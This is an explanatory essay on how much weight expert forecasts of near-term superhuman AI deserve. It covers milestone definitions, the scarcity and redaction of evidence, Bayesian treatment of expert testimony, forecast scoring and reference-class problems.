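# Do expert forecasts count as evidence for near-term superhuman AI when hard data is scarce?

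## What is being forecast, and why is hard data scarce?

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists yet, and claims about when one will arrive rest largely on judgement-based forecasts, in which a person weighs the evidence informally and states a probability or a date. AI researchers, practised forecasters and staff at AI companies all make such forecasts, and their dates have moved much closer. In 2020 the forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, put artificial general intelligence about 50 years away. By February 2026 they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. People disagree about how much an outsider can learn from such forecasts.

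The disagreement became more pressing in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The biggest influence on their new dates was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of how far AI now speeds up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its testers found most informative. The public therefore has only part of the underlying data with which to check METR's judgement and the forecasters' interpretation of it.

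### The milestones

Forecasters who give different dates often have different events in mind. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers about two events that sound almost alike. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has its own series of stages. Public debate is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the newsletter Planned Obsolescence quotes more than one definition of that term.

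| Milestone | What has to be true | Who uses the term |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI can do all coding | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers working without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues |
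| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
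| AGI, in OpenAI's definition | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Planned Obsolescence, quoting OpenAI |

TED-AI comes closest to superhuman AI as defined above. SAR is much narrower because it concerns one occupation, and the distance between the two is a central point of dispute. Tadepalli, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), objects that the AI Futures Project treats the passage from SAR to TED-AI as one more research problem, which automated researchers would then solve. People who expect a long wait usually deny this because they think progress beyond AI research depends on things that faster AI research does not supply, such as data from other fields of work. METR's findings on the automation of AI research at one company do not help answer that question. A forecast of SAR in 2027 therefore does not by itself imply superhuman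 AI in 2027 or soon after. Lifland and colleagues are less sure of TED-AI than of SAR, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

A forecast date is close to useless unless its milestone is stated. HLMI is more demanding than superhuman AI in some ways, since it covers every task, including physical ones (the same survey asked about folding laundry and wiring a house), and requires the machines to be cheaper than people. But it is measured against human workers, while superhuman AI has to beat the best experts. A system that outthought every living scientist but could not wire a house would be superhuman AI without being HLMI. It is hard to see how machines could do every task and still be unable to do some occupation, yet the researchers' combined forecast in 2023 reached 50% for HLMI in 2047 and for FAOL only in 2116.

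AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. OpenAI's definition requires systems to outperform humans at most valuable work. Wikipedia's, which Planned Obsolescence also quotes, requires AI to match people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Metaculus uses four conditions, which 80,000 Hours considers too strict in requiring general robotic abilities, which lag behind other AI abilities, and too lenient in leaving out long independent projects and new scientific ideas. An AI system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

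Most of these definitions concern what AI could do, regardless of whether anyone uses it. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year. SAR depends on whether a company would prefer its machines or a team of excellent people if it had to choose, and no company is likely to face exactly that choice. AI might therefore reach a milestone without immediately affecting employment or output figures, and forecasters could keep arguing about whether it had been reached.

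"Near-term" means within about five years, which from December 2026 is by the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project's dates are well inside that window. The surveys' central dates are later, although the 2023 survey that forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 also forecast a 10% chance by 2027.

### Why the evidence runs short

There is plenty of data about AI, but little of it bears directly on the step from current systems to superhuman AI. Systems in December 2026 carry out long programming tasks, solve hard mathematical problems and do part of the research at the companies that build them. METR's updated measurements show some abilities still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. METR also found the models weaker at work that calls for judgement.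 It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Superhuman AI has never existed, so forecasters can't estimate its likelihood from past arrivals the way an insurer estimates the risk of a house fire from past fires. They have to pick a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar enough, and reasonable people pick different ones: earlier technologies, earlier predictions about AI, or the last few years of progress extended forward. The lack of precedent also delays any check on the forecasters. Predictions about 2027 can be checked soon, but those about 2047 can't be checked for another two decades.

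Tests of present systems are the obvious substitute, but they have two weaknesses. The more obvious one is saturation. If a model already solves 95 tasks out of 100, a far better successor can gain only five points, so the test no longer separates a small advance from a large one. *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes a thread in which Anthropic is said to describe all of its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR raised the same difficulty in November 2026, adding the words "and are getting harder to measure" to the title *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

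The other weakness of tests is that they measure something narrower than what people want to know. Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can most easily train models on those same tasks, since training by trial and error needs a clear signal of success. Coding and mathematics fit this description, but choosing a promising line of research does not, because the answer may take months to show. Scores may therefore rise fastest in the areas that are least informative about the rest. Epoch AI, a research group, makes this criticism of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Hundreds of experts helped build GDPval, at a cost that probably ran to millions of dollars, but Epoch AI still considers the whole approach of predicting automation from benchmarks fundamentally flawed and compares it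 to searching under a streetlight.

Attempts to fix this narrowness reintroduce judgement. METR estimates that some of its newer tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, and its researchers had to decide for themselves whether a test designed by a model was any good. This is sensible, but it means that "hard data" about the most advanced abilities already contains a fair amount of expert opinion.

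Better evidence exists, but a few companies hold much of it. They see their next models months before the public does, and they can observe how using those models affects their own research. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and it will apply again whenever the evidence is most interesting. A report can also rely on unpublished evidence without any redaction to show it. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, it found no redactions that it had been asked to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that the company's case relied substantially on unpublished internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

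Even full access would leave some questions open. Much of what METR saw at Anthropic in the autumn had several plausible explanations, and METR reported that the company's own researchers shared its uncertainty.

### Where the forecasts come from

Surveys put the same questions to many people in a field. AI Impacts, a research project, runs the longest series on AI, surveying researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and AI Impacts' list of earlier rounds report 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. A large sample limits the effect of a few unusual respondents, but the typical respondent may have spent only minutes on each answer and has no special training in prediction.

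A panel is smaller and questions the same people more than once. One example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026. It compared AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. One question used METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time the task takes a human. Participants forecast when a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more 80% of the time. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

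In forecasting tournaments, participants answer many questions, and the organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known. In one 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters estimated when AGI would arrive, but nobody can score those answers yet. Metaculus works similarly but has no closing day, so its users can revise their forecasts as news comes in. On prediction markets, people trade contracts instead. If a contract pays one dollar when an event happens, a price of 30 cents serves as a rough probability of 30%.

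Some forecasts come from quantitative models, but these depend on judgment more than they appear to. The AI Futures Project's model calculates dates from inputs, several of which a person has to choose. One is the rate at which AI improves at "research taste", roughly the ability to pick good experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, sets it at 3.0, and a colleague sets it at 2.1. Using the colleague's value in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time from automated coding to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. The AI Futures Project openly acknowledges this, along with a further gap between the two forecasters' dates for automated coding, which it attributes to intuition.

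Among insiders, leaders of AI companies were saying in January 2025 that AGI would come in two to five years. 80,000 Hours notes that they have the best view of the next generation of systems and also the strongest motive to hype them. METR's work at Anthropic is unusual in that outsiders examine an insider's evidence and then give their own estimate.

### Reading and scoring a probability

The word "median" has two uses here. A single forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The year 2047 for HLMI was calculated in a third way. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Their respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption,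 and the AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so neither forecast would be wrong if governments halted the work in 2027.

A resolved question is one whose answer is now known, and the usual way to mark a forecast on it is the Brier score. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the difference:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

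A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question gets 0.25.

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 80% of the time. A forecaster who says 0.8 each time gets an average score of 0.16. A forecaster who says 0.95 gets about 0.18, which is worse, because each miss scores 0.90 instead of 0.64.

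The score mixes two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Imagine 100 questions, of which 50 turn out "yes". Anna says 0.8 on half of them and 0.2 on the other half; 40 of the first group happen and 10 of the second. She is perfectly calibrated, but she sorts 20 events wrongly. Ben says 0.6 for every event that happens and 0.4 for every event that doesn't. He sorts them all correctly, but his probabilities are far too close to 0.5. Both score 0.16. Someone acting on these forecasts would want to know whether the errors came from calibration or discrimination, because moving Ben's probabilities closer to 0 and 1 would make them excellent, but a similar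 adjustment can't fix Anna's sorting errors.

Judging forecasters by their scores requires many questions, and the arrival of superhuman AI is only one. Lifland and colleagues gave a range of probabilities for TED-AI arriving before 2028. If it arrives by then, a forecaster who said 0.65 scores 0.12 and one who said 0.35 scores 0.42; if it doesn't, the scores swap. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. In January 2028, either the 0.65 or the 0.35 forecaster will look much better than the other, and the difference could easily be luck.

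## When does someone's opinion count as evidence?

A forecaster's opinion is evidence in the same way as any other observation. If she says "soon" rather than "not for decades", her answer supports a claim when she was more likely to give it if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio, which measures that support, is the probability of her answer if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

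Bayes' rule turns this ratio into a change of belief, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9: one chance for, nine against. Then

odds after hearing the opinion = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener gives superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, then asks an expert. If it will arrive by then, 60% of experts would say "soon". If it won't, 30% would. Hearing "soon" therefore doubles the listener's odds (60/30 = 2) from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability to 2/11, or about 18%. Hearing "not soon" would instead multiply the odds by 40/70 and lower the probability to about 6%.

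If 60% of experts would say "soon" whether or not superhuman AI is near, the ratio is 1 and the listener's estimate stays at 10%, however eminent the expert. An expert who rarely says "soon" can provide stronger evidence when she does than one who says it often. If she would say it 20% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 4 and the listener's estimate rises to 31%, even though she would fail to foresee the arrival of superhuman AI four times out of five.

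The listener has to guess the percentages, because nobody has a record of what experts say before superhuman AI arrives. But she can include her uncertainty about the expert in the calculation. Say she thinks it equally likely that the expert follows the 60/30 pattern or says "soon" 60% of the time regardless. The chance of hearing "soon" if the claim is false is then 45%, the ratio is 1.33, and she moves from 10% to about 13%, so the opinion still counts as evidence, though weaker. She could ignore it completely only if she were sure it had no connection with the truth, or if the possibility that the expert says "soon" more often when the claim is false roughly cancelled out the opposite possibility.

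### Experts as instruments

Decision theorists worked out this approach in the 1970s. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented what he called the first theory of using experts that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compared the mind to a measuring instrument, like a ruler for length or a pendulum for time. An instrument can read too high or too low and still be useful to someone who knows how far off it is. Their example is a meteorologist who announces a two-thirds chance of rain on many days, but it rains on only half of them. A listener who knows this can still use his badly calibrated forecasts by reading "two-thirds" as one half.

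In the general version, the expert states a probability and the listener treats it as data. To interpret it, she needs some idea of what numbers the expert tends to give for events that happen and for events that don't. Lindley and colleagues work through a case in which the listener initially gives the event a 50% chance. She expects the expert to say around 73% if the event is coming and around 27% if it isn't, with a lot of scatter in both cases. The expert says 67%. She considers that answer about three times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't, so she raises her probability to 75%. If the expert had said 82%, she would have raised it to 92%.

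She ends up more confident than the expert because she takes this expert to be cautious and corrects for it. A different listener who started at 10% would apply the same factor of three and reach only 25%. The expert's 67% could properly leave one person at 75% and another at 25%, and neither should simply copy the number.

Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with instruments has limits. A surveyor can measure the same distance ten times and average out the errors, but a person asked for the same probability ten times will remember her earlier answers, so averaging them helps less.

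Another objection is that the method requires too much of the listener. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, imagines opening a weather app and being astonished to see a 30% chance of a hurricane in London on Thursday. To use Bayes' rule, you need your own earlier probability for the hurricane and an estimate of how likely the app was to show exactly 30% with or without one coming. Most people have neither. Even if they did have an opinion about London hurricanes, it is unclear why it should matter when the forecaster knows the subject and they don't.

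### Copying the expert

The alternative is to defer. Roussos quotes a definition by the philosopher Haim Gaifman, on which an expert, for you, is someone whose probability you would adopt as soon as you knew it. In symbols, with P for your own probabilities,

P(event | the expert's probability is x) = x

Adopting an expert's probability makes good sense if she is calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Real experts are not perfectly calibrated, but Roussos argues that a layperson who doesn't know which way an expert errs will still usually do better by copying her than by sticking to an uninformed guess. He thinks the layperson should then adjust her other beliefs to fit the expert's number. For example, someone who accepts a 60% chance of rain should also revise her estimate of the chance that she'll be late for work.

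Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that this kind of deference combines two things: trusting the expert's information and trusting her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. They can come apart. Suppose your forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You may trust her judgement completely and still be wrong to copy her number. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding:

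P(event | the expert has probabilities P′) = P′(event | what you know and she doesn't)

Elga calls someone you treat this way a guru. He compares the change to Ned Hall's 1994 revision of the principle linking a person's confidence to objective chance. An employee who has used an unreleased AI model is in the cloud-seeder's position when she reads an outsider's forecast, so she has to ask what the outsider would say after a week with the model.

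Most advisers deserve less trust than even this. If the forecaster says it will rain eggplants tomorrow, Elga will conclude that she is crazy, not that her forecast is right. A sufficiently surprising forecast is evidence about the forecaster as well as the event, which is one reason the same short AI timeline can impress one reader and make another distrust the forecaster.

Trusting a forecaster also doesn't have to mean copying her forecast. *Local Trust*, an essay on relying on other people's probabilities, gives an example in which Alice is clearly a better weather forecaster than the listener. Alice says 75%, but the listener's best estimate after hearing her is 70%. If the listener had to choose between Alice's forecast and her own original one, she would take Alice's. But she does better by combining them, because her own forecast reflects some information that Alice's doesn't.

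Disagreement among experts is the worst problem with pure deference to AI forecasts. Nobody can adopt two different probabilities for the same event. If a listener defers to one expert and then to another, she ends up with the second expert's probability, and Roussos concedes that a deference model can't solve this. Published dates for advanced AI differ by decades, so a reader has to do the harder work of asking what each forecaster knows and how she tends to err.

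### What if the listener already has the evidence?

Suppose an expert says superhuman AI is coming soon only because she has studied a chart of AI progress, and the chart supports that claim with a likelihood ratio of 3. A listener who starts at 10% and studies the chart herself should reach 25%. If she then hears the expert and multiplies the odds by 3 again, she reaches 50%, which is too high because she has counted the chart twice. She should instead multiply by the probability of the expert's opinion if the claim is true *and the chart looks as it does*, divided by its probability if the claim is false and the chart looks the same. If the chart fully determines what the expert says, that ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 25%.

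If the expert also has unpublished test results with a likelihood ratio of 2, the listener should double her odds, which raises her probability from 25% to 40%. She should update only on the part of the expert's evidence that she doesn't already have.

Hearing an expert's opinion can move a listener's estimate further from the expert's. Suppose an expert raises her probability for a claim from 10% to 25% because of something she has seen, which triples her odds. A listener who is at 40% for unrelated reasons, and who trusts the expert's reading of the new evidence, should also triple their odds. That takes the listener up to 67%, even though the expert's figure is only 25%.

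Morris proved in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977) that a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by her own and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If she gives "yes" a 70% chance on a yes-or-no question and the expert does too, she should move to 84%. That is reasonable if they reached 70% independently, but wrong if they both read the same report. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* calls this an essential shortcoming, because the rule gives the decision maker no way to express how much her assessment and the expert's depend on each other.

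Lifland and colleagues' latest forecast dates draw heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. A reader who revises her estimate because of METR's conclusions, and then revises it by the same amount again when she sees the new dates, is counting much of METR's evidence twice.

### Does a judgement replace the evidence behind it?

In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009), the philosopher Brian Weatherson asks how many pieces of evidence a person has after she studies some evidence and forms a judgement based on it. She might have two, the original evidence and the fact of her judgement. Or she might have only one, either because the original evidence makes the fact of her judgement redundant or because the judgement makes the original evidence redundant.

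The technical term for this redundancy is screening off. A detective looks for fingerprints at a crime scene because they suggest that the suspect was there. Once she knows for certain that he was there, the fingerprints add nothing to the case against him, so his presence screens them off. Weatherson argues against the idea that judgements screen off evidence in the same way, so that once someone has reached a conclusion, only the conclusion counts.

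Elga holds that if you and someone you consider equally competent study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, you should give both conclusions equal weight. He imagines two friends watching a horse race, each confident that a different horse won. If you could reasonably stay 70% sure that you were right, your friend's disagreement alone would give you some evidence that you are the better judge of races, which Elga finds absurd. He concludes that you should decide how far to trust an adviser before thinking through the disputed question, and not trust her less afterwards because she reached a different answer.

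Weatherson replies that the evidence is still there. He borrows a case from David Christensen in which two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, split a restaurant bill and add a 20% tip. One calculates a share of $42 and the other $45. Christensen says they should become about equally confident in the two answers. But suppose the bill was $70. Half of that is $35, and 20% of $35 is $7, so the arithmetic still supports $42 even if the two judgements cancel out.

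Weatherson has two further arguments. One concerns a doctor who is 12 hours into her shift, when (in the story) doctors tend to be overcautious. The symptoms suggest a drug, but there is a real chance it would do harm, and more tests would settle whether to prescribe it. If her judgement had replaced the medical evidence, she should correct it for the known bias towards caution and prescribe the drug without testing. Weatherson calls that a horrible breach of good practice. His other argument is a regress. If a judgement replaces the evidence, then her next judgement, about what to make of the first one, replaces the first, and so on until she has no evidence left.

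If he is right, people who can follow the technical arguments about AI shouldn't discard those arguments after seeing a table of expert medians. Expert opinion can still be useful to them, because, as Elga points out, people can differ in judgement as well as information. Two people can look at the same chart when only one of them knows which data points are unreliable. The more skilled reader's opinion is then evidence for the other about what the chart supports. An expert's opinion stops being informative only for a listener who has all of the expert's evidence and reads it at least as well.

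### Evidence of evidence

Usually, though, the listener hasn't seen the evidence. She knows only that a competent person has looked at something and been convinced. Richard Feldman, another philosopher, defended the natural response in 2007 with the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence". If you have reason to think there is evidence for a claim, you have some reason to believe the claim.

Evidence that someone has evidence for a claim is not always evidence for the claim itself. *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson, 2011) shows this with a pack of cards. Somebody draws a card at random, and John knows which card it is. You learn only that it is black. This doubles the chance that John knows it is the ace of spades, which would be conclusive evidence that it is an ace. But the card is no more likely to be an ace than before. The probability was 4 in 52 and is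 now 2 in 26, because learning that the card is black rules out the two red aces and doubles the probability of each black one.

Fitelson also has a counterexample to the obvious repair, which is to ask whether the two pieces of evidence jointly support the claim. In it, you learn that Joe has a full head of white hair. This makes it more likely that he is over 35, and that John, who knows Joe's age, knows he is over 35. Being over 35 is some evidence that Joe is bald, but a full head of white hair rules that out.

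Comesaña and Tal report in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)* that Feldman denied the card case was a real counterexample to his principle. They defend the slogan but consider its truth trivial. They also proposed a version for cases where nothing defeats the evidence. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, rejects two earlier attempts to refute that version and constructs his own counterexample. For practical purposes, the most useful contribution is *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, which identifies a condition under which the slogan holds. Roughly, the news must bear on the claim only through the evidence it points to. The card case breaks this condition because the colour of the card also affects the chance of the other three aces.

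Most expert testimony comes close to meeting this condition. When a researcher who has seen unpublished results says "soon", her statement normally bears on the date of superhuman AI only through whatever persuaded her. But exceptions are easy to imagine. For example, you might hear that an insider was impressed by a model's score on an internal test, and also that the answers had leaked into the model's training data. As in the case of Joe's hair, you would then know both that she has what looks like evidence and that it is no good.

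### "Opinions are not data"

Sceptics sometimes dismiss AI forecasts by saying that opinions are not data. The strongest version of this objection is that an opinion contains no new measurement, only a person's interpretation of existing ones, so anyone who wants to know about AI should look at those measurements directly. Experts' ability to forecast the arrival of superhuman AI has also never been tested.

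Looking at the measurements is good advice for people who can get and understand them. The public can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study, so METR's opinion is the nearest available substitute. The lack of testing is a more serious objection, but it only moves the likelihood ratio towards 1 and gives no reason to set it at exactly 1. Lindley and colleagues held that the question was how to correct and improve judgements, not whether to take them at face value or reject them.

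The sceptics are right that expertise and sincerity are not enough to make an opinion evidence. A brilliant researcher who has said "ten years away" every year for thirty years would probably have said it this year whatever had happened in the laboratories, so hearing it again should not change anyone's mind. If she changed her forecast to three years, it would be worth finding out why.

Someone's opinion about when superhuman AI will arrive is informative only if they have access to something that already differs depending on whether it is near. If the date depends on obstacles that nobody has encountered yet, even a very clever person's forecast won't track it. An opinion based only on evidence also can't be stronger than the strongest evidence that could have led to it, and it is informative only to a listener who lacks that evidence or the skill to interpret it.

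She also needs a rough idea of what the speaker would have said if the claim were false, which is the hardest condition to meet. A motive to say "soon" whether or not it is true raises that 30% towards 60%, and a mistake that many experts share makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. She can check her guess about weather forecasters against thousands of past days, but for superhuman AI she has to supply the number herself, and much of the disagreement over how much weight expert forecasts deserve is about that number.

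## Can a probability mean anything for an event without precedent?

Some critics distrust any probability given for superhuman AI because nothing like it has happened before. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful case for this distrust in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Their subject is the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, not when superhuman AI will arrive, and some of their arguments apply to arrival dates much better than others.

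They write that if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask to see their evidence. They think people forget to ask in debates about AI because numbers usually come from a reliable method and so look more solid than a vague worry. In their view, a forecaster can back up a number only by counting past cases, deducing it from a theory, or relying on her own judgement. They argue that the first two are unavailable for extinction from AI and that the third isn't good enough for governments.

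### The sceptics' case

Counting past cases gives a useful probability when those cases resemble the new one. If a car insurer used the records of a different set of drivers, its estimate of your risk might change by 20%, which is good enough for insurance. No past case closely resembles extinction from AI. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

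One example of deducing a probability is Sherlock Holmes, who says before a stakeout that his chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds. He has deduced that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, so the only thing left to chance is which bust contains it. The closest real case is estimating the risk from asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physics gives them a rough idea of how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it has to match the human brain, but that assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation.

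The remaining basis for a probability is judgement, or feelings expressed as numbers. The main evidence on such judgements comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. After participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on a chart.

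The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, cites a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. People whose answers depend this much on the format probably had no definite probability in mind.

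Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge rare events, because mistakes about such events barely affect scores. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event and reports it. A second forecaster, G, does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Their average Brier scores differ by roughly 0.01 cubed, or one in a million, which is far smaller than the variation due to luck. F would need about a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, F would still need about a hundred million.

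### Which parts apply to arrival dates?

The argument about rare events hardly applies here. Most people who take near-term superhuman AI seriously give it a probability between a few per cent and two-thirds, and in that range scores distinguish good forecasters from bad ones well. If a type of event happens 20% of the time, a forecaster who always says 20% has a 95% chance of outscoring one who always says 50% over about 25 questions. Superhuman AI can arrive only once, but forecasters can be scored on smaller AI milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted such milestones well is likely to keep doing so.

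The arrival date of superhuman AI also depends on fewer events than extinction does. For AI to cause extinction, somebody has to build a sufficiently powerful system, people have to lose control of it, and it then has to kill everyone. The date depends only on the first step, and tests of current models are most relevant to that step.

But forecasters can make a predicted date easy to check by defining the milestone so narrowly that it becomes unimportant. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast because the question required only good performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought that definition was too weak to matter for policy. They write that if they had believed the same forecast about AGI in a fuller sense, they would have wanted governments to treat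 a safe transition to it as a global priority.

The difficulty of choosing a reference class remains almost unchanged. Every event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one you choose. Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro, which was a real possibility in 2015. No country had ever left, so it looked unique, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, each of which has its own frequency.

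For AI, people can disagree sharply even when they use the same arithmetic. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability for something that has never happened. If you start with no idea of its yearly chance, and it then fails to happen for n years, the chance that it happens within the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

Applying the rule to superhuman AI requires a decision about which past years were enough like the next five to count.

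| Years that count | Number of years without superhuman AI | Chance of arrival in 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name | 70 | 5/76, about 7% |
| Since 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 5/20, or 25% |
| Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 | 4 | 5/10, or 50% |

Either of the first two rows is defensible, since people have been trying to build thinking machines since the 1950s but have had today's methods only since about 2012. The third is harder to justify, although someone who thinks that large language models changed everything would defend it. The rule also treats every year as equally promising, which is hard to believe when spending on AI has grown so much. But a forecaster who drops the rule for that reason has to estimate how much more promising 2027 is than 1977, and can't get that estimate from a table of past years.

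Philosophers have often treated this as a difficulty only for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the main rival accounts face it as well, including those that define probability as a person's confidence. He suggests treating every probability as conditional, so that we look for an event's chance given certain facts rather than its one true chance. This clears up the conceptual puzzle, but he concedes that you still have to decide which facts to use. An expert who gives a date "on judgement" has made the same choice as the person filling in the table, but in her head, where it is harder for anyone else to check.

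### The defence of numbers

The blogger Scott Alexander defends assigning probabilities to events without precedent in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Everyone agrees, he argues, that an expert may call something "very unlikely" without a formal model. But that phrase fits both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy, though the second is much less likely. To separate them, the expert needs a new phrase for each level of likelihood, and listeners have to guess what each one means. A percentage shows the difference more clearly and is no more presumptuous than the phrase it replaces.

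Alexander also explains how one probability can be better than another for an event that happens only once. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Events that the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who used its figures would do better over the years than one who used random figures. That seems to be enough for the number to mean something. The impeachment can't be repeated, but the team's other forecasts can be used to check its methods.

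Success at forecasting impeachments may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if an excellent election forecaster announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would start preparing for aliens. The obvious alternative is to check how well forecasters have done on AI itself.

One of Alexander's arguments is weaker. He writes that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that anyone who finds this absurd must know something after all. This rule fails for arrival dates, because it would give 50% to superhuman AI arriving by 2031, 50% to its arriving between 2032 and 2050, and 50% to its arriving later or never, which adds up to 150%. titotal describes a milder form of the mistake. Ed, an imaginary friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next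 50 years, because being 99% sure that it won't erupt would seem arrogant. His attempt at modesty produces a forecast far above the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000.

But Alexander is right that nobody is completely ignorant about this. People know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to than a minor invention like a new nutcracker. They weigh such facts to reach a judgment, and expressing it as a number makes it easy to compare with other people's.

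Numerical forecasts also show when forecasters change their minds. Metaculus users gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, then 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. That war had no obvious reference class either, and some commentators were still ruling it out that month. Readers could have learned something from the rise even if they didn't trust any single figure.

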